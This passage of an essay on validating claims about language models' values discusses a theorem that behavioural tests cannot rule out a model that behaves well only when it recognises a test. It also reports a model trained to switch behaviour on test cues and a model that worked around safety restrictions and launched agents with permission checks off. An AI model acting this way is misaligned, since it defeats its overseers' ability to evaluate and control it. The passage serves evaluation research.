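2. A model's behaviour can depend on clues that it is in a test.
3. There are at least two possible models that behave identically in every situation in the test but differently elsewhere.

The proof is short. Call the model's rule for choosing actions its policy, and write π(a | h) for the probability that it takes action a after the history h of everything that has happened so far. The probability of a complete test record is then a product, over all its steps, of

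P(tester's next message | history) × π(model's next action | history and message).

The tester's part doesn't depend on which model is taking the test, and by the third assumption the two models' parts are equal throughout the test. So any given record is equally likely from either model. (If behaviour depends on clues, we average over the clues that can occur in the test, and the averages are still equal.) No way of scoring the record can therefore distinguish the models, even if the same test is repeated.

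Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. The first agent always tries to avoid the lava, while the second does so only when there are many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 runs, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time in the test and 0.024 per cent in use, while the second failed 0.008 per cent of the time in the test and 48.381 per cent in use.

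He also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to give one harmless label when its system prompt announced a test and another when the prompt announced ordinary use. It did so perfectly on prompts it hadn't seen before. But when he paraphrased the announcements, it chose the right label only 15.9 per cent of the time and gave neither label two thirds of the time. So a language model can behave this way, but this example was brittle, and a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something was wrong.

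### Does the argument prove too much?

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that two models agree throughout the test and differ elsewhere. It follows almost immediately that the test can't distinguish them. The proof doesn't require evaluation awareness, since it would apply equally to a model that behaved badly only on an untested subject.

Every inference from a sample faces this problem. An engineer who has watched 10,000 lorries cross a bridge can't logically rule out that it will collapse under the next one. She still trusts the bridge because she knows of nothing that would make a bridge behave like that. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that philosophers have long made this general point, and he doesn't claim that his theorem proves a universal impossibility or shows that behavioural tests are useless.

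The argument is more worrying for language models than for bridges because a model could plausibly learn to behave well only in tests. Developers train models by scoring their behaviour, often in artificial environments, and recognising such an environment could help a model score well. The results for Fable 5.2 suggest that at least one model already behaves differently when told it is in a benchmark. So the possibility deserves some weight, but how much has to be settled by evidence rather than by the theorem.

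Realistic tests help by giving the model fewer clues. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any kind of action. I is the mutual information, in natural units, between the clues and whether the situation is a test, which is roughly how much the clues reveal. Suppose that half of all cases are tests, and that even an ideal guesser could identify them only 55 per cent of the time. I is then about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1, so the model's rate of deceiving users can be at most 10 percentage points higher in use than in tests. A tester would have to cut I to a quarter of its value to halve that limit.

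This constraint is real, but it has two weaknesses. First, it depends on what the model could detect, whereas experiments such as the one by Souly and colleagues measure what current models detect when asked. Second, even a difference of 1 percentage point could matter a great deal if the action were dangerous and the model had millions of users.

According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that a test environment that seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. A model can recognise even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

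Another approach is to vary the clues. In the lava example, removing the guardrails from ten of the 1,000 test layouts would almost certainly have exposed the second agent, which failed nearly every time they were missing. The theorem would still apply, but a model would have to be more complicated to pass the test and still behave badly in use. For the same reason, a model that identifies up to a quarter of real cases as possible tests, as one of OpenAI's did, would have to behave well in many of them if it misbehaved only in cases it classed as certainly real.

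Developers can also observe real use. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied on internal trials and on test environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. The thezvi blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* describes this as "realizing the evals are mostly useless" and not relying on them. That seems too harsh, because testers ought to respond to a recognisable test by moving to a less recognisable one. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety restrictions or launched other agents with permission checks turned off. These made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored, so a test with a few hundred scenarios would probably miss them.

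Evidence from inside a model can sometimes distinguish between models that give the same answers. Researchers can suppress a model's recognition of the test and see whether its answers change. If they don't, it is less likely that the model behaves well only when tested. Santos-Grueiro agrees that internal evidence could help, but notes that researchers haven't yet established which internal features correspond to lasting good behaviour and which are only superficial habits. Suppression experiments are also limited, because they can remove only the forms of recognition that researchers have learned to find.

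## What evidence would justify a claim about a model's values?

A claim about a model's values needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what testers have observed. Testers need little more than a model's answers to well-worded questions to say that it endorses honesty when asked, but they need several kinds of evidence that agree with each other to say that it will be honest in new situations where lying would be advantageous. No single test can supply all of that evidence.

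### What benchmark makers do now

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented any evidence of validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

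Even the 53.4 per cent is generous, because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2 per cent of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The coding took some judgement, though, and when second reviewers recoded 46 of the articles, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

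Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions of concepts such as harmlessness. Tests built on established psychological categories can do better, and the reviewers cite one as having clear, widely agreed definitions. But psychologists' agreement on what benevolence means in people doesn't settle what it would mean in a language model.

Several of the review's eight recommendations apply especially to values. One is to define the property precisely, including what it excludes, and to score its parts separately. A test of honesty, for example, should specify whether keeping quiet about something the user would want to know counts as dishonesty, and should score it separately from lying.

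A test should also measure only the property in question. If a task requires knowledge, Bean and colleagues advise testing that knowledge first and adjusting the score. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may be mistaken rather than dishonest. They also recommend drawing test items systematically from a defined range of situations. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 12.3 per cent relied entirely on material that was easy to get, and another 27.0 per cent did so in part. Finally, someone should read the answers marked as failures. If most of the "lies" in an honesty test are the result of misread instructions, the test needs to be fixed.

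### Starting from the claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) offer a method for people who want to draw conclusions from tests. It starts with the claim they want to make. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can support one conclusion but not another.

The user of a test first writes down the claim and asks whether it concerns a construct or something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a certain kind of exam. If it is measurable, did the test measure that very thing? If not, does the score predict it directly, or only by way of some construct? The answers determine which kinds of validity deserve most attention:

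| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? |
| Criterion (which includes predictive validity) | Does the score agree with, or predict, some other accepted measure? |
| Construct | Does the test measure the property, and only the property? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? |

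The paper's main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a model does well on it, the claim that the model can answer similar multiple-choice questions needs content validity, plus external validity if the questions will come in another setting. The claim that it can answer scientific questions in general also needs criterion validity, such as a correlation with results on real graduate exams. The claim that it can reason needs construct validity as well, including evidence that the score doesn't just reflect memorised facts.

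Claims about constructs are the hardest to support because they depend on a theory of how the construct relates to other properties and to behaviour, like the theory of anxiety in Cronbach and Meehl's example. Salaudeen and colleagues say that no explicit theory of this kind exists for AI systems. We would probably expect an honest model to flatter users less, but presumably not to refuse to write a con man's dialogue for a novel. Somebody has to work out such predictions before a test can confirm or refute them.

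### "This model values honesty"

Several different claims can hide behind this sentence. The table lists five, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It endorses honesty when asked | Answers to many questions about honesty, in different wordings and orders | The answers change with the wording |
| It chooses honesty in described dilemmas | Choices in many stories where honesty has a cost | It usually chooses the other option, or its choice follows the order of the options |
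| It is honest in the kinds of task tested | What it tells users, compared with what it says about the same facts when it has no reason to lie | It tells users things that it contradicts elsewhere |
| A general tendency towards honesty explains its behaviour | Different honesty tests agree with each other more than with tests of knowledge, politeness or obedience | The agreement disappears after correcting for those other properties |
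| It will be honest in new, high-stakes settings | Successful predictions about situations unlike the tests, including some where a lie would pay and nobody seems to be checking | Verified lies in such settings, more often than the claim allows |

The weakest claim is only about how a model answers questions, so the evidence for it needs only good coverage of the subject and stable results. It isn't enough to establish the stronger claims, because models' stated values have mostly been poor predictors of what they do. The stronger claims don't depend on it either, since a model could give muddled answers to questions about honesty and still never deceive anyone.

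To test whether a model is honest in a task, a researcher has to find out what the model takes to be true, or they can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. Suppose a model has a data sheet that lists a laptop's battery life as six hours. The researcher first asks a neutral question about the battery life, and the model answers "six hours". The researcher then tells it to sell the laptop, and a customer asks whether the battery will last a ten-hour flight. If the model says yes, it has contradicted its earlier answer, and ignorance can't explain why.

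A model might get a perfect score on honesty tasks without valuing honesty. It may be following an instruction to be accurate, or it may avoid only the kinds of lie that its developer trained it to avoid. To check the first possibility, a researcher can remove the instruction or replace it with one that mildly rewards exaggeration. To check the second, the researcher can test separately whether the model leaves out important facts, hides its own errors or tells users what they want to hear. If models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, a general tendency towards honesty becomes a better explanation than a collection of separate habits.

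The strongest claim should also state a rate, since people who value honesty sometimes lie. If a model tells no lies in n independent situations, the highest lying rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that record (at the usual 95 per cent level) solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a model behaves well in all 300 situations sampled, this only suggests that it misbehaves in less than about 1 per cent of similar situations. Even this does not hold if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test.

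High-stakes situations are rare, so a tester can't collect thousands of them. Any confidence about how a model will behave in them has to rest partly on the preceding claim in the table. If we have good evidence that one general tendency explains a model's honesty in many different cases, we have some reason to expect honesty in the next one. We have much less reason to expect it if the model's record might reflect a dozen separate habits.

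### Checking whether different tests agree

Psychologists have a standard procedure for testing whether several measures reflect the same construct. Donald Campbell, whose warning about social indicators resembles Goodhart's law, described the procedure with Donald Fiske in 1959. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits (discriminant validity).

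Suppose that a researcher measures honesty and politeness in many models, using a questionnaire and human ratings of conversations, and gets these correlations:

| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Honesty by questionnaire, honesty in conversations | 0.50 |
| Honesty by questionnaire, politeness in conversations | 0.20 |
| Honesty by questionnaire, politeness by questionnaire | 0.70 |

Although 0.50 is well above 0.20, the questionnaire's honesty score has more in common with its politeness score than with honesty in conversation. Much of what it measures must be specific to the questionnaire, such as a tendency to give answers that look good.

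*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied this procedure to models playing assigned characters. It compared three pairs of methods on six traits, for a total of 360 tests. The correlation between two measures of the same trait averaged 0.73 and was significantly above zero in 99 per cent of the tests. But it was higher than every correlation between different traits, both across methods and within one method, in only 68 per cent. The two traits that the measures separated least well from the others were creative imagination and intellectual curiosity. Psychologists treat both as parts of a broader trait, openness, so some overlap is natural. Like other research on assigned characters, this doesn't show that a model has a profile of its own.

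Other studies report convergent validity using less demanding tests. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) found discriminant and predictive validity in the responses of four older models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3, and convergent validity in all except LLaMA-2. Its statistics include the average variance extracted, which is the share of the variation in a set of items that their intended construct explains. This statistic can miss a bias that all the items share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared a new questionnaire with an established one, so both measures were self-reports. It then ran a much better test, checking the new questionnaire against human ratings of 2,500 replies, and found a gap between the models' self-reports and their behavior.

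The number of models also limits what such studies can show. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.27 to 0.80. Comparing two correlations, as discriminant validity requires, takes even more data.

A failed test isn't always evidence against the construct it was meant to measure. In Schwartz's theory, the basic values form a circle in which neighbours, such as benevolence and universalism, go together and opposites, such as benevolence and achievement, tend to conflict. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews research in which models' questionnaire answers didn't show this pattern. But other researchers largely recovered the circle when they inferred values from models' free text. The models may therefore have had values with this structure that the questionnaires failed to measure. Or they may have learned the pattern from human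 writing and reproduce it in text, regardless of how they would act when values conflict.

### Looking for a common factor

With scores on many tests, a researcher can estimate the underlying properties directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by a co-author of the 445-benchmark review, begins with the standard latent factor model,

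x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L contains the "loadings", which measure how strongly each ability affects each score, and e is error. If two benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, both should have clearly positive loadings on the same hidden ability, and a history quiz should have a smaller one.

Language models complicate this because larger models do better at nearly everything. A factor that looks like general intelligence may mostly reflect size. Kearns therefore let the number of parameters n influence each ability,

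f = w log n + ε,

where w is the effect of size and ε is whatever size doesn't explain. He also replaced the usual straight line between ability and score with a logistic curve. He fitted the model to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

A standard factor analysis of these data produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared and was moderately related to size. The new method produced three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by ignoring size, but his own comparisons suggest that the logistic curve made most of the difference. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent). Including size did give a better balance between fit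 and simplicity.

In a harder test of the method, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the leading alternative. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task. The method is a promising way to define what "these benchmarks measure the same ability" means, but there isn't yet good evidence that it predicts better.

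Applying the analysis to values would be even harder. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice tests of ability, and none concerns safety or alignment. In a set of value questionnaires, the dominant factor might be a habit of giving approved answers, just as model size may be the dominant factor in ability tests. Researchers can put a model's size into the equation because it is a known number, but they have no comparable number for this habit. To separate the habit from the values, the analysis would have to include other kinds of measure, such as rated conversations.

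The evidence would also need to come from many models that differ from each other. Kearns mentions earlier researchers who started with 3,862 models from the same public leaderboard and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones. For values, the number of independent cases may be closer to the number of developers.

### Separating a value from its surface features

A single experiment can sometimes settle a question that correlations leave open. If a value and some superficial feature always occur together, a researcher can separate them and see which one the model follows. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test what models learn from a user's choices.

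In the first phase, a model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. The user might always prefer an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The second phase swaps the styles. The model must predict whether the same user would choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally. If it predicts the assistant that avoids harm, it has followed the value. Otherwise, it has followed the style.

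The nine models, from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. More examples made no difference. Telling the models to follow the value raised the rate to 33 per cent, while letting them reason before answering lowered it to 25. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values the options expressed, the models could match values to options accurately, so they seem to have trouble working out which value explains a user's choices.

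A low rate isn't strictly an error, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. In the study's validation, 91 per cent of people's predictions followed the value, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so we don't know what people would predict from the examples alone. The result therefore shows that these older models lean strongly towards surface features, but not how far they fall short of people.

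The benchmark also concerns how well a model learns a user's values, which is different from what the model itself values. But the design would work for that too. Suppose the honest option in a set of dilemmas is usually also the more polite one, and a model chooses it 90 per cent of the time. The researcher rewrites the stories so that the honest option is the blunt one, and the model now chooses it 40 per cent of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, honesty and politeness then have weights h and k such that

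h + k = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and h − k = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41,

so h is 0.90 and k is 1.30. The model does lean towards honesty, and with politeness equal it should choose the honest option 71 per cent of the time. But politeness matters more to its choices, which the original score of 90 per cent concealed. (These figures are invented.)

### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also study how a model responds to its users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude then labelled the values expressed in each reply, which let the researchers, who work at Anthropic, avoid reading private conversations.

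"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 different values expressed by Claude. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4 per cent of conversations, professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Many others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries", for example, was especially common in advice about relationships.

This evidence comes from conversations in which people weren't testing anything, rather than from a questionnaire. But how often a value appears partly reflects what users ask for. A model that writes many job applications will often express professionalism, whatever its inclinations. When Claude supported a value that the user had expressed, it expressed the same value itself in about a fifth of cases. In those cases, Claude may have held the value or may have been going along with the user.

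The most informative conversations are the 3.0 per cent in which Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted, because complying would have been easier. Claude's values matched the user's in only 1.2 per cent of these conversations, and Claude stated its values more openly when it resisted. However, most of the requests it resisted probably broke Anthropic's rules, so the resistance could reflect training to refuse certain requests rather than a wider concern for the people they might harm.

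The study has two weaknesses as evidence about honesty. It left out conversations that were mainly about facts, where false statements would be easiest to identify. Also, a label such as "transparency" describes how a reply looks, and a skilled deceiver's replies would look transparent too. Human reviewers judged 98.8 per cent of the extracted values accurate, which suggests that the labels describe the text well but doesn't show that the replies were true.

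Huang and colleagues recognise that conversations alone can't fully reveal a model's underlying values, and that using Claude to judge Claude may introduce bias. Their method also can't assess a model before its release. It works best alongside controlled tests. An experiment can show that a model stays honest when lying would benefit it, and records of use can show whether its behaviour outside the experiment fits that result.

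### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers have suppressed models' recognition that they are being tested to see whether their behaviour changes, and a similar experiment could help study honesty. Researchers would look for a pattern of activity that appears when a model says something it has elsewhere called false, then test whether the model lies less when they suppress the pattern and more when they strengthen it. A change in how often the model lies would support a causal claim, which correlations between scores can't do. Kearns suggests such interventions as a next step for his own method.

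An internal pattern that seems to track deception is also a measure, and it needs validating. If the researcher found it by instructing the model to lie, it may represent playing a part or following an odd instruction. It should also appear when the model deceives someone unprompted, and be absent when the model writes fiction or makes an honest mistake. Suppressing it should leave the model's knowledge and politeness largely unchanged. Internal evidence that meets these conditions could add a great deal to a good behavioural record. Otherwise, researchers have mostly replaced the question of what the model's answers measure with the question of what the pattern measures.

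### How much evidence is enough?

Probably no test would ever meet these standards for the strongest claim about honesty, but few decisions depend on that claim. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the same claim, with the same evidence, can justify going ahead in one context and stopping in another. They advise people to decide how much risk they will accept before looking at the evidence, and to demand more evidence where the possible harm is greater.

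The amount of testing a model needs depends on how much a lie would cost. If using the model saves b per task and a lie costs c, using it makes sense when the probability of a lie is below b/c. Suppose a shop saves £1 on every customer email that a model drafts, and a false statement costs it £50 in refunds and goodwill. The shop can accept a rate of up to 2 per cent, so 300 realistic trials without a false statement are enough. An insurer saves the same £1, but a false statement about cover could cost a customer £10,000. It needs a rate below 0.01 per cent, which would take about 30,000 trials without a false statement.

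The insurer can reduce the risk without waiting for a better test. It can have an employee check all the model's statements about cover, which makes a lie less likely to do harm, or limit the model to questions about opening hours. It has to consider the customer's loss as well as its own. For such decisions, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that developers, domain experts, outside auditors and other stakeholders meet to examine how well the evidence supports the claim.

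Claims that compare models often need less evidence than absolute claims. A buyer who has already decided to use one of two models only needs to know which is more likely to be honest in the buyer's work. A test that exaggerates both models' honesty by the same amount still ranks them correctly. But a test misleads the buyer if it favours one model, for instance because the developer trained that model on similar questions.
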